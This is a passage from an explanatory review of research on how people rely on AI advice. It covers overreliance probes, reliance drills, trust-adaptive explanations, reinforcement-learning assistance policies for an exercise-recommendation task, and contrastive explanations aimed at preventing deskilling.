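This is an inference from the averages, and the study did not test it. The difference in accuracy between 0.05 and 0.08 was not significant. In the smaller first experiment, not-overreliers using the overreliers' policy only matched the AI's accuracy and were no faster than with their own policy. Participants in the second experiment first spent six minutes with random assistance, and people who followed the single rule from the start might learn to use the AI differently.

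### Uncertainty based on the right answer

The policy's main weakness is its measure of uncertainty. The researchers counted the AI as uncertain whenever its recommendation was wrong, and as certain whenever it was right or suboptimal. No deployed system has this information, and one that did could withhold its wrong recommendations from everyone.

A rough calculation suggests how much this assumption could have helped overreliers. Wrong recommendations earn no points, so a person who copied every answer the policy showed would match the AI's 0.70. The policy hid the AI's answer on the remaining fifth of questions. With five medicines to choose from, as in the puzzle, random guessing on those questions would add at least 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Someone who only copied and guessed would beat the AI by about 0.04, slightly more than the 0.03 by which overreliers beat it. Their improvement does not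 necessarily mean that they became better at judging advice.

Real confidence estimates are much less informative, even when they are accurate on average. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, simulated an AI whose confidence was spread evenly between 50 and 95 per cent and was perfectly calibrated, so that answers given with 80 per cent confidence were right 80 per cent of the time. If that AI hid the least confident fifth of its answers, more than half of the hidden answers would be right, and it would hide only about a third of its mistakes, so overreliers would still see most of the bad advice. Swaroop and colleagues acknowledge that good estimates of uncertainty may be unrealistic for a trained model, but did not measure how much of the benefit would remain with poorer estimates.

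### Giving wrong advice on purpose

Probes also require a system to mislead the person it is supposed to help. This is harmless when the decisions are about imaginary aliens, but in a hospital it could harm patients, because the overreliers a probe is meant to identify are also the people most likely to act on it.

Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose a similar test for workplaces and discuss how to limit the harm it could do. In one example, an AI drafts doctors' emails to patients and plants a small medical error in about one in a thousand. The system stops the doctor from sending that email, and doctors can suspend the drills when a message is urgent. For work such as nuclear command, they would allow drills only in a separate training environment. They also warn that staff may become anxious about being tricked,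 start rejecting good advice or turn to unmonitored AI tools, so they recommend a debriefing after every drill.

These precautions would make it much harder to classify people quickly. With one planted error per thousand emails, a doctor would handle about 2,000 emails before completing two probes, while participants in the first alien experiment completed two in their first seven questions. Those participants also received no feedback during the session.

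Early probes may change the behaviour they are meant to measure. Indiana University's *Reducing Polarization through Generative AI* summarises research by Antino Kim, which found that early errors damaged people's trust in an AI more than later ones. In the first 2025 experiment, people saw a probe as early as the third question.

Swaroop and colleagues compare probes to threat image projection in airport baggage screening. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that many airports project stored images of guns, knives and bombs onto X-rays of real bags. Many countries require this. Under European Union rules, screeners who miss too many of the false threats must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

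The comparison supports the idea of testing people on the job, but the airport system uses false threats, whereas a probe is false advice. A screener who spots a planted gun learns at once that it was a test, and one who misses it has not let a real weapon through. But a doctor who follows a probe about a real patient may harm that patient. An invented patient would be safer, but Swaroop and colleagues concede that doctors would know the patient was fake.

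Even airport screeners can sometimes recognise the tests. When 51 of them rated 600 of these images, they judged about a third to have a visual flaw or show an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse.

Planted tests can also keep people alert, though Swaroop and colleagues used them only for measurement. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) found that planted targets helped people notice rare real ones, but mainly when the two looked alike. If the same is true of AI errors, easy planted tests would do little to prepare people for subtle mistakes.

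### Adapting to trust

Srinivasan and Thomason's own method of assistance does not require giving people deliberately wrong advice or knowing the AI's errors in advance. It adapts to how much a person says they trust the AI at that moment, instead of assigning the person to a group early on.

Srinivasan and Thomason gave each participant 30 problems. Laypeople answered science questions with two options, and doctors chose among four diagnoses. For each problem, participants answered alone, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and then made a final choice. Afterward they learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The researchers measured overreliance as the share of the AI's wrong answers that participants switched to, counting only problems where they had first disagreed with the AI. This leaves out cases where participants had already chosen the same wrong answer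 on their own, which Doshi-Velez's experiments include.

Trust predicted both kinds of error. Doctors accepted 26 per cent of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8 per cent when it was lower. They rejected 68 per cent of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40 per cent otherwise.

The adaptive system was therefore designed to counter whichever error was more likely. It added an explanation supporting the AI's answer when trust fell below 5, and reasons the answer might be wrong when trust rose above 8. In tests with a simulated AI and 30 laypeople or 20 doctors per condition, each kind of explanation reduced the error it targeted. Always showing supporting explanations made the doctors less accurate. For laypeople with high trust, a ten-second pause before the final answer also reduced overreliance, much like the cognitive forcing designs.

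Srinivasan and Thomason then repeated the science test with a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, and 30 people in each of two groups.

| Measure | No adaptation | Adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Underreliance when trust was below 5 | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Overreliance when trust was above 8 | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Accuracy when trust was below 5 or above 8 | 58.4% | 67.8% |

These accuracy figures cover only moments of very low or high trust, so they are not directly comparable to the averages in the alien experiments. Some people contributed many more of those moments than others. When the researchers instead averaged each person's results in the simulated-AI tests, most conditions had fewer than ten people with enough data to measure overreliance or underreliance at those trust levels.

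The method also has practical drawbacks. People had to rate their trust after every problem, and they did so knowing whether the AI had been right, which people in most workplaces can't find out so soon. Srinivasan and Thomason tried instead to estimate trust from each person's interactions, but their best model's estimates correlated only moderately with people's ratings (0.51), and none of their methods reliably detected very low or very high trust.

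## Assistance designed to improve human skill, 2024 to 2026

The experiments on time pressure and personalised assistance measured how well people decide with an AI's help. Two studies by overlapping teams also tested people afterwards, without the AI, to see whether they had learned anything. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, which Doshi-Velez did not co-author, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) trained assistance policies to improve either accuracy or learning. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, which she did co-author, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) changed what the explanations contain.

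Both teams were concerned about deskilling, the gradual loss of a skill that people no longer practise. The 2025 paper cites research by Rinta-Kahila and colleagues on people who had spent years using an automated system to manage fixed assets. Their accounting skills had declined, but nobody noticed until the system was gone. Gajos and Mamykina found in 2022 that people who saw AI recommendations with explanations did not get better at a task, even though the explanations contained facts they could have learned. People who saw only the explanations did improve. The two newer studies tested whether beginners gain a skill during a short online session, not whether people lose one they already have, as the accounting staff did.

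### The exercise-recommendation task

Both studies used a task that the researchers designed with a kinesiologist on the team. Participants read about a fictional person and recommended exercise for them. One of these fictional people, Daniel, is a 31-year-old cook who is obese and gets little exercise. He wants to lose weight and become more flexible, prefers to exercise alone and indoors, and has access to a gym.

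In the 2024 version, participants chose between two sets of exercises. For Daniel, one set was pilates, tai chi and yoga, and the other was running, dancing and rope skipping. The first set is better because pilates supports flexibility. In the 2025 version, participants picked the best of seven exercises: aerobics, bicycling, boxing, a mix of jogging and walking, pilates, resistance training and swimming. A guess is right half the time in the 2024 version and one time in seven in the 2025 version, so scores from the two studies are not comparable.

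Both studies simulated the AI. In the 2024 version, when the AI was wrong, its explanation was true but irrelevant. For example, it might recommend running to someone who wanted flexibility, explaining that running makes full use of the person's fitness.

### Learning a policy from recorded decisions

Reinforcement learning finds a policy by estimating which action earns the most reward in each situation, or state. Because the offline kind works from recorded interactions, the researchers could inspect the policy before anyone used it. Buçinca and colleagues described each state with five variables:

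- the person's Need for Cognition (low or high)
- the concept that decides the question (intensity, goal, medical condition or safety)
- the AI's uncertainty, which they set from whether its answer was actually right or wrong
- the person's accuracy so far on that concept (above or below 60 per cent)
- the person's score on three unaided questions at the start (above or below half)

This gives 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 64 states. In each state, the policy could choose no assistance, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation (AI-before), or a button that showed both on demand.

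The reward for each decision was:

r = (1 − λ)p + λd

Here p is 1 if the person answers the current question correctly and 0 if not, and d scores a later question on the same concept the same way, except that the person answers it without help. The weight λ sets how much learning counts. If someone gets a question right with the AI's help but misses the later one, the reward with λ = 0.5 is (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 0) = 0.5. The reward would be 1 with λ = 0, which counts only accuracy, and 0 with λ = 1, which counts only learning.

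To collect data, the researchers gave 142 people 24 questions each with varying assistance, and tested them without help before, between and after two blocks of these questions. They then used Q-learning, which keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-term reward for taking action a in state s. It updates the estimate after each recorded decision:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α(r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

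The learning rate α controls how much each decision changes the estimate. The term max Q(s′, a′) is the best estimated reward available on the next question, and γ controls how much that future reward counts. After 200 passes through the data, the policy picks the action with the highest Q in each state.

For the accuracy policy, the researchers set both λ and γ to 0. The update does not account for the future, so each Q settles close to the average score people earned with that form of assistance in that state. For the learning policy, they set λ to 1 and γ to 0.99.

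There was little data for this purpose, especially on learning. The 142 people made 3,408 assisted decisions, an average of about 13 for each of the 256 combinations of state and assistance. The learning reward came from only 852 test answers, because each person answered one question per concept after each block.

The resulting policies still made sense. When the AI was right, the accuracy policy mostly showed the AI's recommendation and explanation, or the explanation alone. When the AI was wrong, the policy usually showed nothing to people high in Need for Cognition, and either nothing or the on-demand button to people low in it. For people low in Need for Cognition, the button was almost the same as no assistance, because in the recorded data they clicked it only 21 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for the others.

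The learning policy gave people low in Need for Cognition more explanations without recommendations, the form of assistance from which people had learned in Gajos and Mamykina's study. The policy did not distinguish between right and wrong recommendations, probably because the explanations contained true facts in both cases.

### Better decisions, but little extra learning

The first test compared the two policies with AI-before on every question. The 316 participants answered six questions alone, then 21 with assistance, then six more alone. In the second test, 964 participants answered nine questions alone, then 15 with assistance, then nine more alone. This test added a combined policy (λ = 0.5) and two more baselines, one that gave only explanations on every question and one that chose the assistance at random.

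The accuracy policy produced significantly more correct decisions than every baseline in both tests, for people low and high in Need for Cognition. Some groups also achieved human-AI complementarity, but the group differed between tests. In the first test, people high in Need for Cognition scored 0.75 with the accuracy policy, compared with 0.59 for people alone and 0.71 for the AI. In the second, people low in Need for Cognition scored 0.77, compared with 0.73 for the AI.

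Like the personalised policy for the alien task, this policy had a large advantage because it had access to the right answer. If it had shown every right recommendation in the first test and hidden every wrong one, a person who copied the recommendations they saw and otherwise guessed would have scored 0.714 + (0.286 × 0.5) ≈ 0.86. Participants scored well below that, perhaps partly because the policy sometimes hid right recommendations too.

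The rewards covered accuracy and learning but not appropriate reliance. Hiding bad advice also gives people no practice in recognising it.

The results for learning were much weaker. In the first test, people low in Need for Cognition did better on the final unaided questions after the learning policy than after the accuracy policy (p = 0.02). But they did not do significantly better than people who had received AI-before, the ordinary form of assistance, throughout (p = 0.80). People high in Need for Cognition learned about the same amount with every policy. In the second test, the six policies did not differ significantly in either group. Neither test included a group that worked without AI throughout, so the results cannot separate the effect of assistance from that of practice.

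Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the second test may have given people too little chance to learn, since it had six fewer assisted questions. The explanations also covered facts about exercise but not how to weigh one need against another, which the task often required. In the second test, people high in Need for Cognition believed they had learned more with the accuracy and combined policies than with the learning policy, but their scores showed no such difference.

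In the second test, people low in Need for Cognition learned more from explanations alone than from AI-before (p = 0.04), but they also overrelied more (p = 0.04). They may have read the explanations carefully and found the misleading ones convincing, which would complicate the usual account that people follow bad advice because they do not think about it. The evidence is modest because a comparison of all six policies found no significant difference in learning.

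Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) later renamed the manuscript *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, and *ACM Transactions on Computer-Human Interaction* published it in 2026. The five authors did not change, according to the manuscript and the *Publications* list of Harvard's Center for Human-driven AI Research and Methods (CHARM). A news item from Harvard's engineering school, SEAS, instead names Maja Malaya as a co-author with Buçinca and Gajos. Malaya worked with them on the cognitive forcing paper but is not an author of this one. The news item also says that the system takes account of the AI's confidence, but in these experiments it used whether the AI was right.

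### Explaining why another answer is worse

In the journal manuscript, Buçinca and colleagues attribute the weak learning results partly to a shortage of assistance that reliably teaches people. The 2025 study with Doshi-Velez tested a new kind of assistance.

Most AI systems give unilateral explanations, which contain only the reasons for the AI's own choice. These may not help someone who had a different answer in mind. A doctor who learns that a drug treats three of a patient's symptoms still does not know why it is better than another drug that treats the same three. A contrastive explanation compares the two drugs, which is close to what the primary care providers in Doshi-Velez and Gajos's interviews wanted.

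To give such an explanation before the person has answered, a system has to predict what they are likely to get wrong. The researchers built one with four modules:

1. The AI task model recommends an answer.
2. The human model predicts a different answer that people are likely to choose.
3. The contrast module calculates how the two answers differ.
4. The presentation module, which uses the language model GPT-4, turns the differences into an explanation.

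The human model came from a small study in which 20 people each chose exercises for five characters without help. Each choice of one exercise over six others gave six comparisons, or 600 in all. The researchers used these to estimate how much weight people give to intensity, goals and preferences. The model then scored every exercise for a new character, and the highest-scoring one that differed from the AI's recommendation became the alternative. In tests on new data, the model predicted which of two exercises people would prefer with 69 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

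The human model represented the average person, but it was better at the task than most individuals. It picked the expert model's answer for 60 per cent of 50 new characters, whereas participants working alone were right about 30 per cent of the time. When the two models agreed, the researchers used the human model's second choice as the alternative. As a result, the exercise shown on screen as the one "many people" would choose was often not the one the model predicted to be most popular.

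The contrast module used weights estimated from the kinesiologist's choices. It scored how well each exercise matched the character on seven dimensions: two for intensity, three for goals and two for preferences. It then multiplied each score by the expert's weight and subtracted:

Δ = (weights × scores for the AI's choice) − (weights × scores for the alternative)

The multiplication and subtraction are done separately for each dimension. A positive difference is a reason to prefer the AI's choice, and a negative one is a reason to prefer the alternative. The explanation omits dimensions with a difference of zero.

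Natalie is a 62-year-old retiree who wants to build muscle and become more flexible. She is not very active and likes indoor and group activities. The AI recommends pilates, and the human model predicts resistance training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pilates gets 3 weighted points for flexibility and 1 for muscle, while resistance training gets 0 for flexibility and 2 for muscle, so the differences are +3 and −1. The explanation in the study began with the concession that resistance training may build more muscle, then gave the reasons pilates is better for flexibility. The unilateral explanation for the same recommendation also covered intensity and Natalie's preferences, but did not mention resistance training.

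### Did people decide better without the AI?

The researchers analysed results from 628 people. Each answered five questions alone, then 14 under one of five conditions, then five more alone. The AI was right on ten of the 14. Three groups saw its advice before deciding, each with a different explanation: a unilateral one, a contrastive one using the predicted alternative, or a contrastive one using a random alternative. A fourth group answered first and then saw why the AI's choice was better than their own, and the fifth had no AI.

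Participants also rated how competent, how free to choose, and how connected to the AI they felt. The rating of connection included trust. "Higher" and "lower" in the table mark groups that differed significantly from each other.

| Condition | Later unaided accuracy | Overreliance rate | Felt competence | Felt autonomy | Connection to the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive, predicted alternative | 0.47 | 0.58 | Higher | Higher | Higher |
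| Contrastive, after an initial decision | 0.43 | 0.59 | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| Contrastive, random alternative | 0.41 | 0.54 | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| Unilateral | 0.39 | 0.58 | Higher | Lower | Higher |
| No AI | 0.32 | – | Lower | Higher | – |

The later accuracy figures are adjusted for people's accuracy on the first five questions. People who had seen the predicted alternative scored significantly higher than those who had seen unilateral explanations (0.47 versus 0.39, p = 0.02), a difference of 0.4 of a question on a five-question test. They did not do significantly worse during the assisted questions, where the two groups scored 0.56 and 0.58.

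All three contrastive groups also did significantly better than the group without AI. One of the study's exclusion rules may have enlarged these gaps. It removed people who scored below 20 per cent or chose the same exercise more than half the time, but only from the groups with AI. Adjusting for people's first scores should reduce this effect but may not remove it. The comparison between contrastive and unilateral explanations is safer because the rule applied to both.

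It is less clear whether predicting people's mistakes helped. The predicted alternative was only marginally better than a random one (p = 0.09). Contrastive explanations are also more focused than unilateral ones and give people two options to compare, and either feature could aid learning whichever alternative is shown. But the comparison may understate the value of a good prediction, because a random choice among six exercises will sometimes be the predicted one, and even the others usually suited the character in some way. The researchers expect models of individual users to do better than their model of the average person.

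Participants who gave their own answer first did not learn significantly more than the unilateral group, or significantly less than the group with predicted alternatives, even though their actual choice should have been the ideal alternative to contrast with the AI's. Participants whose first answer matched the AI's received a unilateral explanation, so they saw fewer contrasts. The group's first answers improved over the session, while the group without AI showed no overall improvement. The main drawback was that these participants reported less competence, autonomy and connection to the AI than people who saw a predicted alternative before deciding.

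However, how competent people felt was uncorrelated with how much they learned. Need for Cognition, on which the 2024 policies depended, made no significant difference to learning here either. Actively open-minded thinking, a questionnaire measure of how willing people are to consider other views, did make a difference. With predicted alternatives, people who scored high on it reached 0.52 on the later questions, compared with 0.42 for the rest (p = 0.01).

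### When the explanation defends a mistake

Contrastive explanations did not reduce overreliance. When the AI was wrong, participants with AI chose the best exercise 14 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for people answering the same questions without it. Having participants answer first did not help either, although it was one of the cognitive forcing designs that reduced overreliance in the meal experiment. Buçinca and colleagues think explaining why someone's own answer is worse may be especially persuasive.

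The way they simulated errors made the wrong advice particularly hard to resist. For a wrong recommendation, they used the human model's most likely mistake and contrasted it with the next most likely one. The advice therefore favored an error that people were already inclined to make over an option that was usually even less suitable. The overreliance rate of 0.58 partly reflects this overlap between the simulated AI's mistakes and people's own. A real AI might make errors that people find easier to spot, but one trained on human decisions could well repeat common human mistakes.

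The explanations were meant to contain only true facts, even when the recommendation was wrong. Buçinca checked GPT-4's text and found only occasional confusion about whether a character preferred to be indoors or outdoors. If an AI supported its mistakes with false facts, people might learn those just as well as true ones. The researchers therefore recommend showing contrastive explanations only when the AI is confident.

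The later questions immediately followed the assisted ones, so they measured what people remembered within a single session. The participants were online workers learning simple facts about exercise. Experts have less to gain from such facts, and in jobs such as hiring there may be fewer clear facts to learn. Nobody retested the participants after a delay or spent months following people who used contrastive explanations at work, though deskilling would matter most over that timescale.
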